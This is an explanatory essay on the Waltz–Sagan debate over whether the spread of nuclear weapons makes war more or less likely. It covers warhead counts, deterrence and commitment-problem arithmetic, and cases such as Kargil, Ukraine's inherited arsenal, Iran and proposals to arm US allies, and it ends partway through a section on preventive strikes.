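# The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and the Risk of War, with Its Implications for Military AI

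## The question, the nuclear-armed states and the basic terms

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have such weapons today, and most governments would like to prevent a tenth from acquiring them. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) observed that public discussion takes the danger of proliferation for granted, while scholars of international security have long argued about it. Some think that more nuclear-armed states would make war rarer because each would fear the others' bombs, while others think war would become more likely because someone will eventually mishandle the weapons. Governments now face a version of the same question about military uses of artificial intelligence.

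Two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, shaped the dispute. In 1981 Waltz published a short monograph subtitled "More May Be Better". Sagan, of Stanford University, replied in 1994 with an article in the journal *International Security*, which he later revised as "More Will Be Worse". In 1995 they published versions of both essays, with rebuttals, in a joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*. The 2003 edition, *A Debate Renewed*, added material on terrorism, missile defence and the conflict between India and Pakistan. The third edition, *An Enduring Debate*, published by W. W. Norton in November 2012, added chapters on North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

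Waltz held that nuclear weapons make the damage from war so great, and so obvious, that even small arsenals frighten states into caution. Sagan holds that the military organisations in charge of the weapons, with their fixed routines and narrow interests, will make mistakes that lead to deliberate or accidental war unless strong civilian control checks them. People who agree with Waltz that the spread of nuclear weapons will lower the overall danger of war are called proliferation optimists, and those who expect it to raise the danger are called proliferation pessimists.

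### Four meanings of "war risk"

Who is right depends partly on what "the risk of war" means. It can mean the chance of any fighting between two states, even a border clash. It can also mean the chance of a major war, in which large armies fight and a state could lose much of its territory or cease to exist. A third meaning is the chance that anyone uses a nuclear weapon in an attack or sets one off by mistake. A fourth is expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the number of people each possible war would kill by that war's probability and adding up the results.

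When a state acquires nuclear weapons, different measures of the risk of war can move in opposite directions. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later they fought for almost two months in the mountains near Kargil, in Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had crossed the line that divides the territory. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, set that war against what the political scientist Devin Hagerty had called an ironclad law, that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. Kargil breaks that law if any war counts, but an optimist can argue that it was not a major war, because Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line and the fighting never spread to the plains. The two countries fought again in May 2025. India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation,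 according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Expected deaths can rise even when the chance of major war falls. Suppose that two hostile states without nuclear weapons have a 2 per cent chance each year of fighting a war that would kill 500,000 people, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. Both then acquire nuclear weapons. Fear cuts the annual chance of the conventional war to 0.2 per cent, but there is now also a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear exchange that would kill 20 million. The annual chance of major war of either kind has fallen from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but expected deaths have more than doubled, to 21,000 a year.

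These numbers are invented, and different ones could make arming look much better or much worse. In this example, arming saves lives only if the chance of a nuclear exchange stays below 0.045 per cent a year, or about once in 2,200 years. The nuclear age has lasted 81 years, and counting the years separately for every hostile pair of nuclear states brings the total to only a few hundred. So the absence of nuclear war to date, though reassuring, cannot settle the question of expected deaths.

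Some of the disagreement between the two camps comes from their focus on different outcomes. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, defined peace as the absence of general war among the major states. He thought further use of nuclear weapons was unlikely but always possible, and added that if weak states did use them, "the world will not end". *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of the second edition of his joint book with Sagan, recounts that he expected the limited use of a few warheads would probably shock the two sides into backing down. Sagan's argument is largely about how nuclear weapons come to go off. It is quite possible for Waltz to be right about major war and Sagan about nuclear use.

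The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate a completely unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is true if the question is whether a nuclear weapon will ever go off, but less true if the question is how many deaths to expect, since that estimate also has to include the wars that deterrence prevented. One accidental explosion at a remote base would be a disaster, but a smaller one than a conventional war that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

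Knopf thinks that nuclear weapons stabilise and destabilise at the same time, and that a government deciding whether to build them therefore faces a trade-off, whichever effect is stronger. He also warns against basing policy on whichever theory predicts better on average, because a theory that is right in most cases is still a poor guide if the few exceptions are nuclear wars.

### Who has nuclear weapons

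*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Armed forces could use about 9,745 of them, some only after preparation. The rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The table lists the states in the order in which they acquired nuclear weapons. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

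| State | First test | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Total, with retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| Israel | No acknowledged test | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
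| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, but the table includes it because, as Wellerstein notes in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, it is widely believed to have had them since the 1960s. North Korea may have enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled fewer. Even the Russian and American figures have become harder to check, because New START, the treaty under which the two governments exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

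A state's first test also may not show when it acquired usable weapons. Pakistan's military ordered the assembly of its first weapon during a crisis over Kashmir in 1990, eight years before the country tested. India exploded a device in 1974 but built no usable weapons until the late 1980s. Jo and Gartzke, who compiled a widely used data set on nuclear programmes, treat possession as a separate phase from having a programme, and they concede that secrecy makes both hard to date. The choice of date determines whether a crisis counts as one between two nuclear-armed states (a symmetric pair) or between a nuclear-armed state and one without the weapons (an asymmetric pair).

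Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. The world's usable stock grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, although no new state acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists sometimes call such growth "vertical proliferation", but "build-up" is plainer and avoids confusion with the spread of weapons to new states.

The spread has been slow. Waltz counted seven nuclear states in 1981, including India and Israel, and thought the world would someday have ten, twelve or eighteen. Forty-five years later it has nine. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found 31 states that at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver.

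The tenth is South Africa, which built six weapons and ended its programme in 1991, according to the Council on Foreign Relations guide *Growing Nuclear Club*. It then dismantled the weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, which they had inherited when the Soviet Union broke up. They agreed in 1992 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and had sent the last of the inherited weapons away by 1996.

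Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear materials. In return, the five promise to work towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's review conference that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. Meanwhile, SIPRI notes that several non-nuclear governments are giving nuclear weapons a larger place in their defence plans.

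### Deterrence, first strikes and the difference between safe and stable

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening punishment that would outweigh the attacker's gains. Waltz distinguished it from defence, which makes the attack itself hard to carry out. The Maginot Line, the forts France built along its border before the Second World War, was an example of defence. France's missile submarines serve as a deterrent because they could destroy an invader's cities, even though they could not stop its army at the frontier.

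The threat works only if a state has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Waltz pointed out that if the Soviet Union of his day had destroyed every American missile on land, the United States would still have had thousands of warheads at sea and thousands of bombs in the air. When both sides lack this capability, each has a reason to strike early, if only because it fears that the other will.

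Preventive and pre-emptive attacks differ in motive. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. In January 1987 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, feared that Pakistan might start a war and considered a pre-emptive attack on its army, but decided against it. The same operation can serve either purpose, and Sagan argues that India's army chief wanted this one for a preventive reason, to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme before it produced a usable arsenal.

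A nuclear arsenal can be safe without being stable, or stable without being safe. A safe arsenal is unlikely to go off by accident, through theft or without authorization. A stable one gives no state a strong incentive to attack first or to escalate. For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles. This was safe because missile crews had no warheads to fire, but it was less clearly stable because an enemy might hope to destroy the stores before China could load the missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that China now keeps about 34 warheads with its operational forces. They think the likely purpose is a stronger second-strike capability. If so, China is accepting a somewhat greater danger of accidents to be surer that it can retaliate.

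### What stable deterrence requires

Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* contains a list of what two rival states must achieve before deterrence between them is stable:

1. There must be no preventive war during the transition, while one state has nuclear weapons and the other is still building them.
2. Both states must have forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate.
3. Neither arsenal may be prone to accidental or unauthorised use.

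Knopf points out that optimists accept these tests. Waltz's similar list from 1981 is worded more strictly on one point, requiring that a force be able to survive without firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. A state that can save its missiles only by launching them at the first radar warning would fail Waltz's test.

The two camps disagree about how hard the tests are to pass. Optimists think they are easy, because any government that understands what a nuclear weapon can do to its cities has every reason to hide its own weapons well and guard them closely. Sagan, a pessimist, argues that armed forces and bureaucracies have to carry out a leader's wishes, and that they may do something the leader never wanted. He is explicit that pessimists are not claiming that the leaders of new nuclear states are mad or their governments feeble.

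The list is also too narrow to establish the optimists' case, because it covers only the ways deterrence can break down into preventive war, a disarming strike or an accident. Two states could pass every test and still fight a limited conventional war. Passing would show only that they had avoided these dangers. As Knopf says, the claim that nuclear weapons prevent wars that would otherwise have happened needs a separate argument.

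## How nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent war between new nuclear states

States use force to conquer, defend, deter and coerce. Waltz based his case for the spread of nuclear weapons on the idea that a new weapon makes war more or less likely depending on which of these it makes easier. He thought nuclear weapons mainly helped states that want to be left alone, though he accepted that their spread would bring more wars if they helped conquerors and blackmailers.

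### Waltz's argument, step by step

The argument starts from the difference between defence and deterrence. Before 1945 a weak state had to rely mostly on defence. It could rarely deter an invader by threatening punishment, because an army usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could do much damage to the enemy's country. A state with a few nuclear weapons can make that threat, because it can destroy a city even while losing the war.

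Waltz argued that leaders who face nuclear weapons take more care. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with little information, expecting an easy victory and some popularity at home. Kennedy and Khrushchev were much more careful in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because each could lose everything. Nuclear states may still fight, but the closer one comes to a large victory, the more likely it is to provoke retaliation, and a victory small enough to avoid retaliation is hardly worth a war.

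Nuclear weapons also remove an old reason for conquest. A country that relies on tanks and infantry wants land between its enemies and its capital, and may attack a neighbour to get it. Extra territory adds little to its security if it can deter attack by threatening nuclear retaliation.

The defender also usually has the stronger will. People will risk more to keep their own country than an invader will to annex part of it, and since both sides know this, the defender's nuclear threat is easier to believe. Waltz therefore concluded that deterrence does not cover land whose ownership two states dispute, because neither is clearly the defender. His example was Israel's hold on the West Bank, but Kashmir fits just as well.

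His last step concerns miscalculation, which he regarded as a main cause of war. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although each thought the two sides were about equal. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 counting on a series of events that were possible but unlikely. To predict the outcome of a conventional war, a government has to guess at things like the course of campaigns and the loyalty of allies. A leader who faces nuclear weapons only has to ask how many of his cities might be destroyed, and he should act the same way whether the answer is two or ten.

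### How small a chance of retaliation is enough

The argument fits into one line of arithmetic. Let *G* be what the attacker expects to gain, *L* the loss it would suffer from nuclear retaliation, and *p* the chance, as the attacker sees it, that retaliation will come. The attack is a bad bet, and deterrence holds, when

*p* × *L* > *G*

If the gain from an attack is worth 1 and the loss from nuclear retaliation is 1,000, any chance of retaliation above 0.1 per cent is enough to deter the attacker. In a conventional war the loss might be only twice the gain, and the attacker would go ahead unless it thought the chance of that loss was above 50 per cent.

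Waltz did not write this formula, but it shows why he thought small arsenals were enough. Suppose a state has ten warheads, and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one on the ground. Nine in ten of the surviving warheads fail to reach a city, and there is only a one in ten chance that the state's leaders, with their country in ruins, would order retaliation. The chance that at least one warhead hits a city is still about 1 per cent, nearly ten times what deterrence requires. A hundred warheads would raise that chance but would not change the attacker's decision.

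By this standard, the Cold War arsenals were far larger than necessary. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Waltz suggested that a new nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies. In 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest, and Waltz doubted that any military adviser could safely promise more. He reasoned the same way about China. Its missiles around 1980 were few, unreliable and probably known to Soviet intelligence, but Soviet leaders still could not be sure of saving Vladivostok, or even Moscow.

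The inequality also explains how a threat to destroy an enemy's cities can deter an attack, even though a country that has already been ruined would gain nothing by carrying it out. Waltz argued that the attacker does not have to believe the country would retaliate, as long as the attacker cannot rule it out.

However, this result can fail in two ways. First, the example assumes that each of the ten warheads survives or is destroyed independently of the others. If a spy has found all ten storage sites, the attacker may expect to destroy every warhead, and *p* drops towards zero. Second, *p* is only a belief. A leader whose advisers have convinced him that the enemy is bluffing will act as if *p* is zero, and no threatened loss, however great, will deter him.

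### Reckless leaders, divided governments and hidden attackers

Waltz argued that this logic would restrain even a dictator, which many people who accept it for Washington and Moscow doubt. He said a ruler need not be reasonable to be deterred, as long as he responds to the threat of harm. He pointed to Idi Amin of Uganda, who slaughtered his own subjects but stopped provoking Britain once British troops seemed likely to come, and to Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who kept a border fight with Egypt in July 1977 from escalating. Rulers want to have a country left to rule, and Waltz could not imagine an Egyptian government risking the four cities where more than a quarter of its people lived in order to destroy Israel.

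He was almost as unworried about unstable governments, because a weapons programme needs years of steady funding and administration, which they can seldom provide. If a nuclear state did fall into civil war, he could not see what use the factions would have for the weapons.

The inequality is harder to apply to leaders who expect to lose everything anyway, because it compares an attack with a peaceful present worth zero. If a dictator expects to be overthrown unless he attacks, and rates that outcome at minus 500, he will be deterred only if he thinks retaliation is more than 50 per cent likely. Waltz admitted that it is easy to imagine Hitler firing nuclear weapons in 1945, but argued that nobody would push a nuclear state to such desperation, and that a ruler's authority may vanish when defeat is certain. For example, Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and no one responded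 to the order.

The example of the gas order fits poorly with the rest of the theory, which treats a state as one person who weighs the costs before acting. If officers can ignore an order to fire, the threat of retaliation is less certain than it seemed, and other officers might fire without an order. Sagan's organisational critique starts from this weakness. Waltz thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, since generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like.

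To retaliate, a state must also know who attacked it. An even chance of identifying the attacker would halve *p*, but if *p* starts at 1 per cent, it would still be well above the threshold of 0.1 per cent. So Waltz could reasonably argue that no government would risk an anonymous strike. He added that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful even about what it said, because the victim of someone else's anonymous attack might blame Libya and retaliate. This is less reassuring than he intended, because it means a state might retaliate against the wrong country. Even certain identification might not deter a terrorist group, because it has no cities to lose and its *L* is therefore very small.

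Waltz's optimism depended on the spread being slow. Governments need time to learn what limits the weapons place on them, and he thought rapid change could be destabilising. He preferred gradual spread to none, but he did not want the United States to promote it. He thought Washington should judge case by case, sometimes pressing a country to stop and sometimes quietly letting it go ahead.

### When each side expects the other to back down

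The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who reviewed the Waltz–Sagan book for The National Interest, thought the debate had missed the main problem. Waltz assumes that a war has an attacker, whom nuclear weapons deter, and a defender. But Hitler did not intend to start a war with Britain in 1939. Each side wanted the other to back down over Poland, and they fought because neither did. If both had had nuclear weapons, it is unclear which side the weapons would have deterred under Waltz's theory.

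If nuclear weapons deter everyone equally, threats achieve nothing, and the theory leaves no room for coercion or bargaining. Yet nuclear states still have disputes and must settle them somehow. Trachtenberg pointed out that a government which believed Waltz could threaten nuclear war over some lesser interest, confident that its rival would yield rather than run any risk.

The same invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Winning the dispute has a value of 1, nuclear war −1,000 and backing down 0. If both sides stand firm, there is a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. Standing firm then has a higher expected value than backing down for any government that is more than about 91 per cent sure its rival will back down. Suppose both governments are 95 per cent sure of this because they accept Waltz's argument. Both stand firm, and the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent, ten times the risk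 that was supposed to deter either of them.

Waltz would reply that the two sides usually know whose interests are more vital, and that nuclear weapons push them to agree on this quickly. His argument is more convincing for an invasion of a homeland than for a dispute over a distant island or a half-recognised border. Trachtenberg argued that when interests are closer to equal, the side more willing to run risks has the advantage, so governments have a reason to seem reckless.

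Cold War leaders did accept large risks. American officials entered the Cuban crisis knowing that it could lead to general war, and Trachtenberg thinks that without a settlement they would probably have invaded the island, even though they believed some of the missiles there would be ready to fire. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. A leader who accepts such odds of losing 1,000 must value the stake at more than 300. Perhaps Kennedy did, or perhaps he expected American superiority to keep the loss well below 1,000. Or leaders in a crisis may not calculate like this at all. Still, Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way out and found one within two weeks, which is roughly what Waltz would have expected.

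### Other explanations of the peace since 1945

Optimists rely heavily on the absence of general war among the great powers since 1945. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, compared the 50 million Europeans who died in the two world wars with the roughly 15,000 who died in Europe's minor wars between 1945 and 1990. He named nuclear weapons as a main cause of the difference, but much else also changed in 1945.

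The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the United States and the Soviet Union would have stayed at peace after 1945 without nuclear weapons. Both had won the Second World War and were largely content with the result. Their leaders remembered how destructive it had been and knew that another world war, even a conventional one, would be ruinous. Soviet doctrine also favoured revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional world war to a jump from the fifth, and argued that nobody tolerably content with life would try either.

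An obvious objection is that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller answered that Europe had largely stopped wanting war by 1939 and that it took Hitler to start another. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, replied to Mueller in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that a government can always hope to win a conventional war with bearable losses. In a nuclear war, he argued, even the winner cannot protect its cities, and the destruction might take only hours.

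Trachtenberg offers a third account, arguing that until about 1963 the Soviet Union tended to give way in crises because the United States had such a lead in nuclear weapons. By the time the lead had gone, the two sides had reached political understandings that made a new confrontation over Berlin much less likely. He also notes that Soviet policy hardened after its first nuclear test in 1949, although Waltz's theory implies it should have become more cautious. Even Waltz gave nuclear weapons only part of the credit and gave the rest to bipolarity, the division of the world between two great powers that each had only one serious rival.

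Nuclear weapons do not bring with them the contentment, settlement or bipolarity that Mueller, Trachtenberg and Waltz credit for the Cold War peace. A state that is unhappy with its borders will still be unhappy with them after its first test, and it may have two or three nuclear-armed rivals. If these other causes were the main reasons for the peace, the Cold War is a poor guide to what new nuclear states will do. Mueller himself is relaxed about proliferation, because he thinks nuclear weapons do little either to keep the peace or to disturb it. Jervis's point seems right as far as it goes, so nuclear weapons probably helped keep the peace. Nobody can tell how much they helped from a single Cold War, which is one reason scholars have turned to statistics on many pairs of states.

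### Ukraine's inherited warheads

In 1993, while Soviet warheads were still in Ukraine, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argued that Ukraine should keep them. He expected relations with Russia to deteriorate, over Crimea among other things. Russia was about three times as powerful by measures such as population and industrial output, so he thought Ukraine could not stop it with conventional forces. He also thought no Western government would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee, which left nuclear weapons as its only reliable deterrent.

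He also calculated that if Russia destroyed every Ukrainian bomber and 90 per cent of the 176 long-range missiles in a surprise attack, the remaining 18 missiles would carry 128 warheads. If only a tenth of those got through, about 13 would hit Russian cities.

Mearsheimer argued for selective proliferation, the idea that some states should have nuclear weapons and others should not. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker had made a more mathematical case for it in 1982. Mearsheimer thought that small European states might be unable to protect their arsenals, which would tempt an enemy to strike first, and that accidents, theft and irrational decisions would become more likely as more states had nuclear weapons. He wanted Europe's great powers, including, in his view, Germany and Ukraine, to have secure nuclear forces and the minor powers to have none. He called this a "Faustian bargain",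 attractive only because a large conventional war seemed worse.

Steven Miller of Harvard replied in the same issue of Foreign Affairs with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), which granted that the arguments from regional peace and Ukrainian security were not trivial but rejected the conclusion. Critics worried that Ukraine would manage the weapons incompetently and that Russia would attack before the arsenal was ready. Mearsheimer thought that Russia would hesitate as long as it could not rule out a few nuclear strikes on its cities.

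Mearsheimer was right about the danger from Russia, which seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, but he was wrong to think that Ukraine would inevitably keep its nuclear weapons. It is doubtful that Ukraine ever had a working deterrent, though many people now conclude that it gave away the one thing that would have saved it.

Moscow held the codes needed to use the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine, according to King's College London's *Would Russia Have Invaded Ukraine if Soviet Nuclear Weapons Had Remained on Ukrainian Soil?*. Accounts differ on how much control Ukraine had. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, compares them in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Mariana Budjeryn's history of the episode. Ukrainian officials told the Americans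 that no missile could leave Ukraine without an order from President Leonid Kravchuk, but Budjeryn found that when Kravchuk asked for a button to block a launch, he learned that his specialists could not build one. Retired Russian officers later told Pifer that Ukrainians alone had guarded the stored warheads. Even on the accounts most favourable to Ukraine, it had custody of the warheads and could veto a launch, but was far from being able to fire the missiles itself.

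Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons "with some effort". But she said the missiles, with ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, were ill suited to nearby Russian targets. This objection does not apply to the 44 bombers and their cruise missiles. Ukraine also had no facilities for designing or producing warheads. Pifer adds that Ukraine would have needed either Russian help or heavy investment to maintain an arsenal, during an economic collapse, and that it would have lost Western aid and partnership by keeping the weapons.

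Few Ukrainians wanted a deterrent. Parliament had declared in July 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that the country would be free of nuclear weapons. Sinovets and Budjeryn studied Ukrainian thinking between 1990 and 1994 and found that the Ukrainian government was claiming to be the weapons' rightful owner, while American leaders assumed that it wanted them to deter Russia.

Ukraine therefore gave up the material and the opportunity to build a deterrent, which would have taken several dangerous years. Had it succeeded in building one, Waltz's theory would apply best to February 2022, when Russian troops advanced on Kyiv and the survival of the state was at stake. The theory would apply much less well to Crimea in 2014, because Russia took the peninsula quickly and with little bloodshed, and a threat to destroy Russian cities over it would have been hard to believe.

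Ukraine's experience shows that an unenforced promise gives little protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but the only new mechanism it created was a duty to consult. Deterrence has also worked in Russia's favour during the war. Kelly (2025), in *Original Version of My Foreign Affairs Essay on South Korean Nuclearization*, argues that fear of Russian nuclear weapons made Washington limit its support for Ukraine.

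### From Iran to America's allies

In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, a 2012 essay in Foreign Affairs, Waltz argued that Israel's nuclear monopoly in the Middle East had caused instability and that an Iranian bomb would restore a balance. He wrote that Iran's leaders were not suicidal and that Israel's arsenal had not set off a wave of proliferation in the region. The political scientist Colin Kahl replied in the same magazine a few months later. He agreed that the leaders were probably not suicidal, but he expected a nuclear Iran to support militant groups more boldly because it would trust its weapons to limit the response.

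Iran had not built a bomb when the United States attacked its underground nuclear facilities in June 2025. After further American and Israeli strikes, Foreign Policy In Focus' *More Nuclear States Is Not a Recipe for Greater Security* concluded that nobody would have attacked a nuclear-armed Iran. That is plausible, but the attacks also happened because of fear that Iran was close to having nuclear weapons.

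The newest candidates for selective proliferation are American allies. For decades the United States has practised extended deterrence, promising to protect allies with its nuclear weapons, and in return they have agreed not to have their own. *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this a "Grand Bargain". The MIT Security Studies Program's *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt 'America First'* says that allies, including Poland, have shown new interest in nuclear weapons because Donald Trump has openly doubted the American promise.

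In *America's Allies Should Go Nuclear*, Graefrath and Raymond (2025) argue that the United States should help Canada, Germany and Japan acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that China might doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war to defend Japan, but could hardly doubt that Japan would risk it to defend itself. All three countries have stable politics and firm civilian control of their armed forces, which addresses some of the common worries about accidents and theft. Graefrath and Raymond expect few other countries to follow, because states mostly arm against existing rivals. Germany's neighbours Britain and France already have nuclear weapons, and Poland might accept sharing an ally's.

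One of their suggestions is that the three countries consider promising never to use nuclear weapons first, at least while American protection lasts, to reassure other countries. This undercuts their other suggestions, because a state that keeps such a promise cannot use its nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion, which is a large part of what Germany would need them for if American troops went home.

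Robert Kelly and Min-Hyung Kim make a similar case for South Korea. Kelly expects the United States to hesitate in a second Korean war as it has over Ukraine. *The Risks of South Korea's Nuclear Armament Under a Troubled Democracy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, argues that the country should first fix the problems in its democracy. Former president Yoon Suk-yeol went on trial over drones that flew above Pyongyang in 2024. Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment describes the flights as an attempt to provoke a North Korean response that would let Yoon declare martial law. If that is right, a democracy and close US ally came near to starting a war for its president's domestic political purposes, and a theory that treats the state as a single, careful decision-maker does not account for that.

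Dalton (2026) gives the fullest reply to this idea in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and Its Discontents*. He doubts that arming allies with nuclear weapons would keep the United States out of their wars. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, China would still have to plan for strikes on American forces in the region. Allies can also change sides or pass the technology on. The United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

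Dalton also doubts that anyone could limit the spread to selected countries. If Germany built nuclear weapons, Poland might want them too, and Russia and China could respond by helping their own friends get them. Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) raises the same objection to Graefrath and Raymond. A chain reaction is most likely in East Asia. Graefrath and Raymond concede that a Japanese bomb might push South Korea to build one, and Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) think that a change in South Korea's nuclear status would put pressure on Tokyo. That chain would still include only two countries, and past fears of twenty or thirty nuclear states have not come true. But both countries would then have new and untested forces facing China and North Korea.

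The two camps also disagree about conventional military spending and how large an arsenal a new nuclear state needs. Waltz expected new nuclear states to spend less on conventional arms, but Dalton finds that most have kept building up their conventional forces because nuclear weapons tend not to deter small attacks. Waltz also thought ten warheads and ten dummies might be enough, while Dalton suggests that an arming state would remain vulnerable to preventive action until it had a survivable arsenal of perhaps 100 warheads. An American ally that set out to build such an arsenal would face several years of danger, possibly without American protection.

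## Attacks on a rival before its nuclear weapons are ready

A state usually needs years to build nuclear weapons, and until it has them, a rival can attack without fearing nuclear retaliation. Waltz divided the development period into a first stage, when the state clearly has no bomb, and a second, when it might have a few. He thought an attack could look sensible only in the first stage, because in the second the attacker might lose a city.

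A state building nuclear weapons risks a preventive attack until they are ready. It must get through this period before it can reach stable deterrence, and the benefits that optimists expect from a new arsenal all come afterward.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Two governments may fight over a weapon that does not exist yet because the state building it cannot credibly promise never to exploit it. Scholars call this a commitment problem. War harms both sides, so both could gain from a deal in which the state made that promise and its rival left the programme alone. The political scientist James Fearon explained that such deals tend to fail because nobody can enforce them. Once the state has its bomb, the rival will have to accept worse terms in every dispute between them, and the state will be tempted to demand those terms whatever it promised earlier.

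Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows that an expected shift in power can cause war even if both governments know each other's strength and motives perfectly and would both prefer peace. The weakening state may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary, whether or not Russia ever invaded anyone. They could not have relied on a Russian promise to hold back, and Fearon thinks there would have been no point in proposing one. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made them much more willing to risk one.

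How large does the shift in power have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a condition. Suppose that war would destroy a fraction *d* of whatever the two states are disputing, and that the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both governments care enough about the future, the weakening state prefers to fight now when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough, but if war would destroy half, no shift is enough, because Δ would have to be more than 1. A first nuclear arsenal causes a large and sudden Δ, but once it exists it also pushes *d* towards 1. In this model, the danger is concentrated in the period before the arsenal is ready and falls afterwards, a result that Waltz and Sagan could both accept.

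Fearon notes that a rising state can give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, as growing powers in old Europe sometimes did by letting their neighbours take compensating territory. The nuclear equivalent is to accept limits on uranium enrichment and let inspectors in. Iran did so in its 2015 agreement with six other governments. The United States left that agreement in 2018, which shows that the stronger side can also have trouble making believable promises.

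A government chooses to start a nuclear programme, but Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as something that just happens, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if rivals could see this choice perfectly, there would be no war, because the threat of attack would deter the government from starting. But a state that thinks it can hide its programme is tempted to build a bomb in secret, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that Iraq no longer had.

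Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, makes the stronger claim that peace always prevails when the decision is transparent. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor is hard to reconcile with this view, since French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited it. Israel's government did not believe that watching Iraq would be enough, and inspectors who count fuel rods cannot know what a ruler will decide in five years.

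### When a strike pays

A government considering an attack can compare what it would save with what it would spend. Let *q* be the chance that a strike stops the rival's programme for good, *H* the harm the government expects from living with the rival's arsenal, and *C* the cost of striking, including any retaliation and the damage to its relations with other countries. The strike pays when

*q* × *H* > *C*

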